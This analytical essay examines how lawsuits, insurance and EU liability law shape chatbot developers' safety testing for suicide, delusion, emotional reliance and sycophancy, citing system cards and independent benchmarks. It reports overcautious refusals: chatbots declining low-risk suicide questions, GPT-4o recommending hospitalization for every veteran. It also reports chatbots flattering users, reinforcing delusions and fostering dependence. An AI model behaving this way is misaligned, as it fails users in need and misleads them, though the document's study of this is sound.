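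Those warnings concern disasters, not individual lawsuits. Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, so a $10m award for one death would equal less than three hours' revenue. The company also made a large net loss in that period, but an award of that size would hardly change the loss. An insurer that threatened to withdraw cover for such claims would therefore have little power over Anthropic. Insurance would be more useful against losses large enough to threaten the company, but insurers may be unable to cover them.

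Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5bn copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If past payments guide a developer's spending on prevention, the settlement gives Anthropic more reason to check where its training data comes from than to study users' distress.

Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of others, however large. Insurers' decisions may affect large developers through such promises. An airline that loses cover for its chatbot under CG 40 47 has good reason to ask the model's supplier to accept the risk instead. If it agrees, the supplier has to worry about whatever the airline might have to pay for, such as invented fares or libels. Someone who talks to the developer's own app every night has no insurer or business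 customer to negotiate for them.

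## What developers test before releasing a chatbot

That user's main protection is whatever testing the developer chooses to do. Before releasing a model, a developer runs it through large sets of test conversations, grades the replies and publishes some of the scores in a system card, a report on the model's safety. If tort law's ranking of injuries influences this testing, the cards should contain earlier and more detailed tests for suicide and violence than for distress, dependence or lost money.

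### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in their conversations. It covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

For each category, the company wrote a guide to what these conversations look like and how ChatGPT should reply. It searched live conversations for warning signs and compared the August version of GPT-5 with an update released on 3 October. Because these conversations are rare, it also assembled more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each category and had an automated system grade the replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies, comparing the update with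 older models.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, live conversations | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings (against GPT-4o) | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in difficult tests, August and October | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

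With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

OpenAI already had what it called "longstanding baseline safety metrics" for suicide and self-harm. The company said it would now add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists both sets of tests as new and says that the company ran them on the August version of GPT-5 only after releasing it. That version's two lowest scores, out of 13 categories, were in these two. OpenAI had therefore released GPT-5 with scores for self-harm but none for delusion, where it later did worst. The scores are low partly because OpenAI deliberately built the tests around conversations that its models were handling badly.

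OpenAI chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not give depression a separate category because, it said, its suicide work already covered the most acute cases. If a chatbot leaves someone depressed but not suicidal, and they show no signs of dependence, they therefore fall outside all three categories and would also struggle to sue.

### Rare events and disagreeing clinicians

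Small errors can greatly change estimates of something this rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged seven more users in every 10,000, its estimate for psychosis and mania would double. The company warns that its estimates may change materially, and it accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases.

The 65% and 80% falls are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A 65% fall could mean undesired replies fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first case would affect ten times as many people.

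Live trials before a release have a similar problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, it cautioned that its measurements from such trials had wide error bars, because undesired replies are very rare and the trials fairly small. In a trial with a million users, about 1,500 would show signs of suicidal intent in a week. If 1% of them were expected to get a bad reply, that would be 15 people, but chance alone could easily make it 11 or 19, so the company could miss a real 25% rise in bad replies.

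The automated tests avoid this problem by using only difficult conversations, but they show much larger improvements than the clinicians saw. On psychosis and mania, failures in the automated tests fell from 73% of replies to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found a drop of 39%. For emotional reliance, the drops were 94% and 42%. For suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI was already testing, they were much closer, at 61% and 52%. The comparison is rough because the clinicians used GPT-4o as their baseline. But tests built from one model's failures tend to overstate how much the next model has improved, since some of those failures happened by chance and would not recur. OpenAI also used the same guides to teach the model and to grade it.

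Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. If two clinicians each rated a random half of the replies desirable, they would agree 50% of the time. If they each rated a random 80% desirable, they would agree 68% of the time, only slightly less than 74%, the midpoint of the observed range. An automated score of 97% may therefore measure compliance with OpenAI's guide more precisely than it measures good care.

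In the guide, OpenAI gives a debatable example of a good reply to a user who would rather talk to AI than to people. ChatGPT gently says that it is there to add to the good things people offer, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might well ask the same question, but it also gives a user who may be too attached to the chatbot a reason to keep talking to it.

### The 2026 system cards

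OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes tests in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to detect it from the whole conversation. These tests cover self-harm and violence. Another set, for users under 18, covers self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI holds its models to a stricter standard on emotional reliance with teenagers than with adults.

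Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published two days earlier, has a chapter on mental health with separate headings for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating. In tests with a single message that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, the model gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time without the safety instructions that Anthropic's app adds, and every time with them. Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user with a persona and goals written by the company's policy staff.

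Those longer tests matter because the suits describe months of conversation. If each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being harmless, a conversation with 100 equally difficult messages would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Real failures are not independent, and a model that has gone along with a user's delusion once may be more likely to do so again.

Anthropic's card has no heading for delusion, emotional reliance or sycophancy, but the company measures some of these elsewhere. *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2026) reports audits for sycophancy and "encouragement of user delusion", on a relative scale that does not show how often either happens. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports on sycophancy in the alignment assessment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than with the mental health tests.

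The table shows the two companies side by side, but their scores are not comparable because each company writes its own tests and decides how hard to make them.

| Harm | Legal category | Who tests for it | First test | Number published? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Physical injury | Both | By March 2023 (GPT-4) | Yes | It did not in June 2026 (Anthropic) |
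| Violence | Physical injury | Both | By March 2023 (GPT-4) | Yes | No pass mark stated |
| Delusion | Mostly emotional distress | Both | October 2025 (OpenAI) | Yes | No pass mark stated |
| Emotional reliance | Emotional distress, if anything | OpenAI | October 2025 | Yes | No pass mark stated |
| Sycophancy | None by itself | Both | December 2022 (Anthropic) | Yes | OpenAI has promised that it can |
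| Bad medical advice | Physical injury | Both, using HealthBench | May 2025 | Yes | No pass mark stated |
| Bad financial advice | Pure economic loss | No dedicated heading; GDPval is closest | September 2025 | For quality of work, not users' losses | No pass mark stated |
| Defamation | Reputation, with its own tort | No dedicated heading; PersonQA is closest | By April 2025 | For errors about people | It did not in April 2025 (o3) |

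### What fits the legal ranking

The dates partly fit the prediction. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described tests for advice on self-harm and for help with planning violence. The company's standard tests for delusion and emotional reliance came more than two and a half years later. OpenAI had already warned of emotional reliance in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, after observing testers tell the model things like "This is our last day together", but the card gave no score for it.

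OpenAI has developed a way for ChatGPT to take account of warning signs spread across a user's conversations. The company says this work covers self-harm and harm to others, and that it might try something similar for biology and cybersecurity. Such a method seems at least as necessary for delusion and dependence, since both can build up over weeks without any single alarming message.

The prediction is most accurate for financial loss. Both September cards report on health advice. Anthropic also tests models on legal and office work, but those tests, like OpenAI's GDPval, measure the quality of the work, not what users lose by following a wrong answer. Some general tests for false statements may catch wrong answers, but they do not measure the losses either.

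OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) acknowledged that most tests in the field had focused on emergencies, which left a gap across other conversations about mental health. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the new benchmark, which is meant to reflect the wider range of things people bring to ChatGPT, such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress. OpenAI was using it within about a month, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

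### Tests for harms that nobody sues over

Sycophancy does not fit the legal ranking, because developers test for it even though nobody can sue over flattery alone. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in December 2022, almost two years before Garcia sued, that larger models more often repeated a user's views back to them (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*). OpenAI reported a sycophancy score in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, about three weeks before the Raines sued.

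OpenAI also did not wait for lawsuits over delusion. It released the update more than a month before Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden sued, and announced its new tests ten days before they did. This is weaker evidence than the early sycophancy tests, since the Raines had already sued and Irwin's mother had written to the company in July. But a company concerned only with damages would have had good reason not to publish the prevalence figures, and Brooks's lawyers used the 0.07% estimate in their complaint.

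Anthropic also tests for political bias and for how Claude handles elections, although a user who gets a slanted answer about a candidate has no claim for damages. The same September card has about four pages on mental health and 27 on whether the model, which cannot sue, might have experiences worth protecting. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but a card written mainly with tort claims in mind would divide its pages quite differently.

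### Whether a bad result stops a release

A test has less effect if the company will release the model regardless of its score. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how its new Claude models responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It still released Claude Fable 5, after changes to the instructions in its own app largely fixed the problem. Businesses that build products on the model do not automatically get those instructions.

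In long test conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 84% of cases without the instructions from Anthropic's app and in all cases with them. Anthropic encourages other companies to add similar safeguards. A small companion app without them could be more dangerous than Anthropic's app, even if it used the same model.

OpenAI runs its tests on conversations without ChatGPT's extra protections, to check that the model itself "meets our safety bar". It does not say what score a model needs. Elsewhere it describes its published tests as "one part" of its decisions about releasing models (OpenAI).

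Cybersecurity tests have firmer consequences. After OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy, it tightened the rules for internal use and paused work that did not comply. The usual lawsuits over chatbots have little to do with cybersecurity. If expected damages decided which tests could hold a model back, suicide-related tests would be a more obvious candidate, since families are already suing over suicides.

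Sycophancy is again the exception among conversational harms. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but trials with users looked good, so the company went ahead. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials were favourable. This is a stronger public commitment than a pass mark nobody outside the company can see, though outsiders would seldom know if OpenAI broke it.

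### Other explanations for the choice of tests

Press attention explains the new tests for delusion and dependence better than tort law does. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Irwin in July 2025, users' public grief over GPT-4o followed, and OpenAI was testing for delusion by October. Reporters also do not rank injuries as courts do. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* mentioned emotional dependence and plans for self-harm in the same sentence. But press attention cannot explain Anthropic's work on sycophancy in 2022, when few people outside the field had heard the term. If press attention drove testing, developers would also be expected to test for defamation, since Robby Starbuck's suits received plenty of coverage.

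Some harms are easier to test than others. A grader can tell whether a reply to a suicidal message mentions a helpline, whereas dependence may take months to develop. Sycophancy is also easy to test: a researcher can ask the same question twice, change only the user's stated opinion, and see whether the answer changes. But ease of testing doesn't explain why developers test financial advice less. Many questions about tax or refunds have a correct answer, so they would be easier to grade than a conversation about psychosis, on which clinicians disagree roughly a quarter of the time.

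The choice of experts probably also affects what developers test. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who are trained to sort emergencies into categories such as psychosis, mania and suicidal intent. They confirmed that the company had chosen the right areas. Debt advisers would presumably have suggested others. Clinical categories also explain why Anthropic tests for disordered eating, which has not featured much in the lawsuits. Emotional reliance is an exception, because it is not a standard diagnosis. OpenAI had been studying it with the MIT Media Lab.

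Researchers' own interests best explain the early work on sycophancy. People who study alignment worry that training on human approval will teach models to please people instead of telling them the truth. Flattery is a mild form of that problem that they can study now. Anthropic still makes sycophancy one of the two main topics in its account of protecting users, alongside suicide and self-harm.

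Developers also have commercial reasons for testing. Tests of medical and professional skill help to sell models. Developers test for excessive caution too, which is unlikely to prompt a lawsuit but may drive customers away. Anthropic measures how often Claude refuses harmless requests, and counts "wet blanket" replies that are too discouraging or moralising. OpenAI checked whether users would notice its new method for combining warning signs, and found no meaningful preference for conversations with or without it.

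The same pressure should discourage a company from looking hard for dependence, since attached users come back. The Decoder contrasts OpenAI's October changes with its earlier efforts to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. OpenAI measured dependence anyway, which suggests that something outweighed its commercial interest. Fear of lawsuits could be part of the reason, because a family suing over a death can use the user's attachment to show how the death came about, as Garcia did.

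Tort law explains the missing tests at least as well as the rival explanations do, but it explains the new tests much less well. Even the absence of tests for bad financial advice is weak evidence that tort law shapes what developers test. Someone who loses $200 to bad advice is no more likely to see a psychiatrist or talk to a reporter than to sue, so press attention and developers' choice of experts would produce the same gap. New statutes have also begun to require some reporting on chatbot safety, which will make it harder to attribute future tests to lawsuits.

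### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests help compare one company's models with another's, which no company's own card can do. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results for 77 versions of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. It created 157 simulated users, many of them difficult cases, and had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with the models. Automated judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour that more than 30 clinical experts had helped to define.

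The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models therefore perform better and more uniformly on suicide, the harm that tort law takes most seriously, than on delusions or mania. But their handling of delusions also improved greatly, even though claimants like Brooks have a poor chance in court. The older models may have behaved differently in the apps people used, because Transluce could test them only through their APIs.

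Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. For instance, it might help with a piece of creative writing even when the details suggested that the piece was about the user's own suicide. A test that checks only whether a model encourages suicide could miss these failures.

Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, consumer apps did not generally make models safer than they were when accessed directly. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's reliance on its app's instructions to correct the June regressions. The finding is an average across companies and behaviours, so the instructions may still work well for Claude, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to check whether they do.

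The evaluation relied partly on the companies it assessed. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations, and they and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access. Transluce published a template of the agreements it signed. The evaluation focused on suicide, psychosis and mania, so it left out most of the slower harms.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face wrote 368 prompts for *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who treat them as companions. All the models they tested reinforced the companionship much more often than they set boundaries. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative design, including whether chatbots try to keep users coming back and whether they favour their own developer's products. Favouring the developer's products could cost users money without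 their ever learning of it, which makes a successful lawsuit very unlikely.

Teenagers have attracted more scrutiny than any other group. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra did better than its predecessor on all six of the company's tests for under-18s. A month later, the campaign group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both results could be right, because OpenAI was comparing a new model with an old one on its own tests, and a model can improve on all of them without becoming safe enough for teenagers.

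## Whether the threat of suits improves care or makes it defensive

A chatbot can do well on many safety tests by refusing to discuss suicide, or by giving little more than a helpline number. Such replies also give a claimant's lawyer little to quote. If developers adopt them out of fear of lawsuits, liability could make transcripts look safer without making users safer. Economists have studied how doctors respond to a similar pressure.

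### Thirty questions about suicide

In August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated how dangerous it would be to answer each of 30 questions, which ranged from requests for statistics to requests for instructions. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

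PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never answered very-high-risk questions about suicide. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions, but Gemini did so only 25% of the time. The chatbots were less consistent on questions between these risk levels. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, while the chatbots hesitated to answer questions from people looking for help.

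Several of the same researchers repeated the test in March 2026 with newer versions of those chatbots, plus Grok and Llama. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) mainly asked whether a model behaves differently in its maker's app than through its API, the connection other businesses use to build products on the model.

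| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers in apps | Direct answers through APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

A direct answer can be a good one. One of the 30 questions came from someone with suicidal thoughts who wanted advice. Grok answered it directly in all 100 runs through the API and in none through the app. A direct answer could be as simple as urging the person to call a crisis line, while an indirect one might be an apology and a link. A test that counted every refusal as safe would give Grok's app a perfect score on this question. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage can do harm.

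*Beyond Simulations* describes the same test on three GPT-5 models and Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Ash never directly answered 20 of the 30 questions. Clinicians had rated only 11 of the 30 as high or very high risk, so Ash avoided at least nine questions that they considered less dangerous. Its indirect replies may still have been kind and useful, but this test cannot show that.

### What happens when the user says no

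Tests that ask a single question also don't show what a chatbot does after giving the helpline number. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

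Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply. A test of first replies alone would have shown almost no difference between them. But when the user declined the recommendation, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped it immediately, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually repeated it through all ten refusals.

Neither approach looks ideal. Gemini asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies during the refusals and hardly ever offered to keep talking. Claude did both every time but rarely mentioned its own limits or urged the user to contact anyone else. However, it returned to the subject in 76% of conversations after the user had moved on. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. Suicide-prevention courses train teachers and other non-clinicians to ask about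 such barriers.

Gemini's replies are roughly what one would expect from a developer worried about lawsuits, since each contains the right advice and little that a lawyer could object to. But when Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions in five product lines, the newer version gave up sooner in all five. In OpenAI's two lines, persistence fell by about half, even though suits against the company were increasing. If suits simply made chatbots more defensive, persistence should have risen.

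The results are limited because real people explain their refusals or change their minds, and because the researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that apps may add. They found that chatbots that gave up sooner presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. A developer that responds to complaints about cold referrals could therefore end up encouraging emotional reliance, which is even harder to sue over.

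### Whether helpline replies help

Nobody has followed chatbot users over time to see whether these replies prevent suicides. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the American support service Crisis Text Line, found no such research on young people. The reviewers consider giving a phone number the bare minimum. They also cite a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice, which suggests that developers may have become too cautious.

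Most of the available evidence comes from people's accounts of their own experiences. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one. One person was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. But 60% took some constructive step after the conversation, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to a friend.

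The survey is weak evidence of how often referrals work, because people who called a helpline instead of opening a chatbot would not have qualified for it. Only four respondents described being actively suicidal. Helplines help people who call them, as Ajmani and colleagues point out, so the difficulty is getting people to call.

Refusals can also shut out people who want to talk. A participant in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents, complained that chatbots would not discuss self-injury and added, "sometimes I need to talk about it." In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals averaged 4.07 and the users 3.64, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Both averages are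 close to neutral, even though the researchers drew their examples from news reports and Reddit posts, which were mostly negative.

This evidence shows that some people find such replies frustrating, but not that the replies cause more deaths or why developers chose them. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, blame developers' wish to avoid liability. They worry that a standard referral could feel like a rejection to a teenager who is confiding in someone for the first time. They would have the chatbot ask about the danger, stay in the conversation and help plan a next step, perhaps by rehearsing a call to a crisis line. Their account of developers' motives is plausible, but they cite no internal documents to support it. Several of them have worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot and would benefit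 from lighter liability.

### OpenAI's partial answers

OpenAI began moving away from outright refusals with GPT-5, in August 2025. Its earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a training method that assesses the reply instead. Training penalises dangerous content and otherwise rewards usefulness, so the model can give general information, leave out the dangerous details and suggest something safer. OpenAI developed this method mainly for questions that have both innocent and harmful uses, but it also suits a user in crisis, who may need conversation without information about methods of self-harm.

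Some claimants want chatbots to refuse or end conversations more readily. The Raines allege that OpenAI replaced refusals with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and they treat this as part of the wrong done to their son. Scott Winters wants a court to make ChatGPT end conversations in medical emergencies. A judge could easily distinguish staying with a suicidal user from helping that user plan a death, but a company lawyer might still prefer a refusal because hardly anyone will sue over one. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, and a family suing over a refusal would have to prove that a longer conversation would have saved the person.

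Suppose that engaging with a million users in crisis prevents 30 deaths and contributes to ten others, while refusing to engage does neither. Engaging therefore saves 20 lives on balance. But if each of the ten families has a 30% chance of winning $10m, the developer expects to pay $30m for those deaths and gains nothing from the 30 it prevented. Negligence law should reduce this expected cost for a careful developer. But a jury will read the transcript of someone who died without seeing any from the people who lived.

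### What malpractice suits do to doctors

Defensive medicine means ordering or avoiding treatment mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) compared the hospital care of elderly Americans with serious heart disease in states that had limited malpractice liability and states that had not. Reforms that directly reduced the legal pressure on doctors cut spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. So some of the care doctors provided under greater legal pressure seems to have done patients little good.

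Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, studied military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers cannot sue over careless treatment. Complete immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, again without measurable harm to patients. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (2017), by Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman, examined nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. It found no fall in hospital spending by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and roughly 4% more spending on doctors' services.

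Suits may also prevent injuries. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals generally became more common after five states capped damages. Malpractice law can therefore both lead doctors to order unnecessary tests and make hospitals more careful.

The percentages do not apply to chatbots. A patient can sue a doctor for missing a disease, so a worried doctor tends to order more tests, which an insurer usually pays for. A worried developer can instead make its chatbot do less. This is more like a surgeon turning away high-risk patients, which is harder to measure because the refused treatment never appears in the spending figures. A developer's decision also changes millions of conversations at once, while a surgeon's affects one patient.

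Chatbots can also be overcautious in the more familiar way, by recommending more care than a patient needs. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of the research, describes a test by Lauderdale and colleagues in which GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran, however urgent the case. Unnecessary admission can be expensive and frightening for the patient, while the developer pays nothing. The test does not show that legal worries caused GPT-4o's recommendations.

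Research on medical implants gives a better idea of what suits might do to smaller companies that build on other firms' models. Around 1990, patients injured by jaw implants began suing DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them, after the implants' manufacturer went bankrupt. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. Patenting of the materials did not fall significantly.

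A large AI developer might likewise stop supplying models to mental health apps if they brought in little revenue and a lot of legal risk. That would remove some dangerous products and some useful ones, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting patents. Congress responded to the implant problem in 1998 by protecting many suppliers from suits over implants they had not made. That solution fits AI less well because an app's maker may have written only a few instructions, while the supplied model produces every word the user reads.

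### Whether suits discourage research into harm

Ramakrishnan objects to relying on lawsuits because the threat of suits adds to the fear of bad publicity that already discourages developers from studying how their models hurt people. Such research may help a company prevent the harm, but it also creates evidence that the model causes harm and that the company knew. Proof of knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Carmakers and chemical companies have the same reasons to avoid such research, but regulators can require them to test their products or report hazards.

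Making developers pay regardless of fault would not remove the problem. Under negligence law, a developer can at least cite its research as proof of care. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed its mental health tests. If fault did not matter, that defence would help much less, while evidence that the model caused harm would be just as damaging.

Ramakrishnan also sees a perverse incentive in how companies release models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of how people used it. If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, a victim may never be able to prove which model was involved. The riskier kind of release can therefore be harder to sue over, although a jury might find the decision to publish careless in itself.

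OpenAI published figures on users in distress in October 2025, while the Raines were suing it, which counts against the claim that the threat of suits stops companies from studying or disclosing harm at all. The threat may still discourage some research. The figures estimated how many users showed signs of distress, not how many ChatGPT had made worse, and OpenAI presented them alongside improvements in its replies. A company preparing to defend its standard of care would have good reason to publish both. Research into whether ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths would be much riskier, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has done any.

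### Making ignorance more expensive

Courts can already hold a company responsible for dangers it should have discovered. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures go further and add damages when a developer injures someone after failing to take reasonable steps to find and disclose the harm, or after failing to hire competent independent investigators.

In the invented example of harm A, a death, the developer expects to pay $3m. Suppose research would raise the family's chance of winning from 30% to 40% without leading to any improvement in the model. The expected payment would rise to $4m, so not doing the research would save $1m. If developers that had not investigated had to pay 50% more in damages, not doing the research would cost $4.5m, and doing it would be cheaper. But victims would collect the extra money only if they won, so the rule would give developers almost no new reason to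 investigate distress or dependence, where victims seldom win.

Another option is to keep some safety research out of court. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals share analyses of their mistakes with specialist safety organisations and generally stops people who sue from obtaining those analyses, though patients can still get their own medical records. A similar rule for chatbots might protect a study of how often models reinforce delusions while still letting a dead user's family obtain the user's conversations and moderation records.

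The difficulty with a privilege for safety research is deciding what counts as research. Judge Conway relied partly on Google's internal warnings about LaMDA when she kept the company in Garcia's case. If those warnings had been privileged, Google might have escaped the suit even though it knew about the danger. A company could also label embarrassing documents as safety research. A rule could limit this by protecting findings only if the company promptly gave them to a regulator or an independent safety body.

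Ramakrishnan doubts that adjusting damages would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, and to let government officials or independent experts check that they do it properly. Required testing could also cover harms that nobody can sue over, but its value would depend heavily on the tests. If the rule required only that a chatbot's first reply to a suicidal user contain a referral, all 17 chatbots in the September 2026 study would have passed almost every time.

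### How suits can improve safety

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents that they would never publish. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry, settled in 1998, made millions of pages of internal records public. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, lawyers who question OpenAI's employees under oath may learn whether staff proposed safeguards that managers rejected, which a voluntary safety report is unlikely to reveal. The public may still not find out, because judges often seal company documents and many cases settle before trial, as Garcia's did.

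Researchers can also learn from old claims. From the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists had doctors study insurers' files on closed malpractice cases. They found that breathing problems had caused many of the worst injuries and that better monitoring could have prevented a large share of them. Monitoring became standard and anaesthesia became much safer, although better drugs and training helped too. Dozens of suits over chatbots could supply similar material if the parties allowed researchers to study the conversations, though the files would overrepresent deaths.

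Compensation matters even if it doesn't change the product, because a family that has lost a parent's income still needs money. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that judges and juries can adapt existing tort rules to AI, as they did for cars and the internet, and that insurers can encourage caution while paying victims. She offers no data on how well suits against AI companies achieve either goal, and few had reached court when she wrote.

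Suits can also bring changes sooner than legislation, as the timing of OpenAI's parental controls suggests. These changes need not be defensive in the medical sense. For example, an alert to a parent can bring a real person into the situation, which a helpline number often fails to do. But it can also put a teenager at risk if the parent is the danger, so a developer has to do more than send an alert in every case.

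Whether suits encourage better conversations depends on what courts accept as reasonable care. If giving a helpline number is enough, a developer could avoid liability even if its chatbot only repeated the number. If expert witnesses persuade juries that a careful developer would also have its chatbot ask about immediate danger and about what keeps the user from seeking help, fear of liability would encourage better replies. Kaveladze and colleagues propose making the standard more predictable by protecting developers that can show they follow agreed guidelines for crisis support. But no one yet knows which replies save lives, so guidelines written now could protect developers whose chatbots give the wrong replies.

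## Laws that widen the kinds of injury that count

A legislature can change which harms developers have to pay for without waiting for a suitable case to reach an appeal court. It can let people sue for a new kind of injury, set a minimum award so that small losses are worth suing over, or require companies to report a harm even if no one sues. Legislators in Europe and the United States have recently tried or proposed all three.

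### Europe adds mental illness

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, while American courts have left that question open.

Claimants can seek compensation only for death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination cannot support a claim by themselves.

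Distress therefore counts only if it amounts to an illness. According to the directive's introductory notes, which refer to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, a doctor must certify the harm, and it must affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Jacob Irwin would probably qualify because he has a psychiatric diagnosis. Allan Brooks has not alleged an illness and would need a doctor to certify one. Users who grieved for GPT-4o would have difficulty qualifying, since the WHO defines prolonged grief disorder as a response to the death of a person. It is less clear whether dependence would count, because the classification includes gaming disorder but no equivalent for chatbots.

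Julia Smakman, writing for the think tank CEPA, imagines a user called Alex whose chatbot reinforces his anxious thoughts for months, until his family gets him professional help. She calls the requirement for a recognised illness "a high bar". It may be lower for someone like Alex, because anxiety disorders and depression are common diagnoses, but proving that the chatbot caused the illness looks harder.

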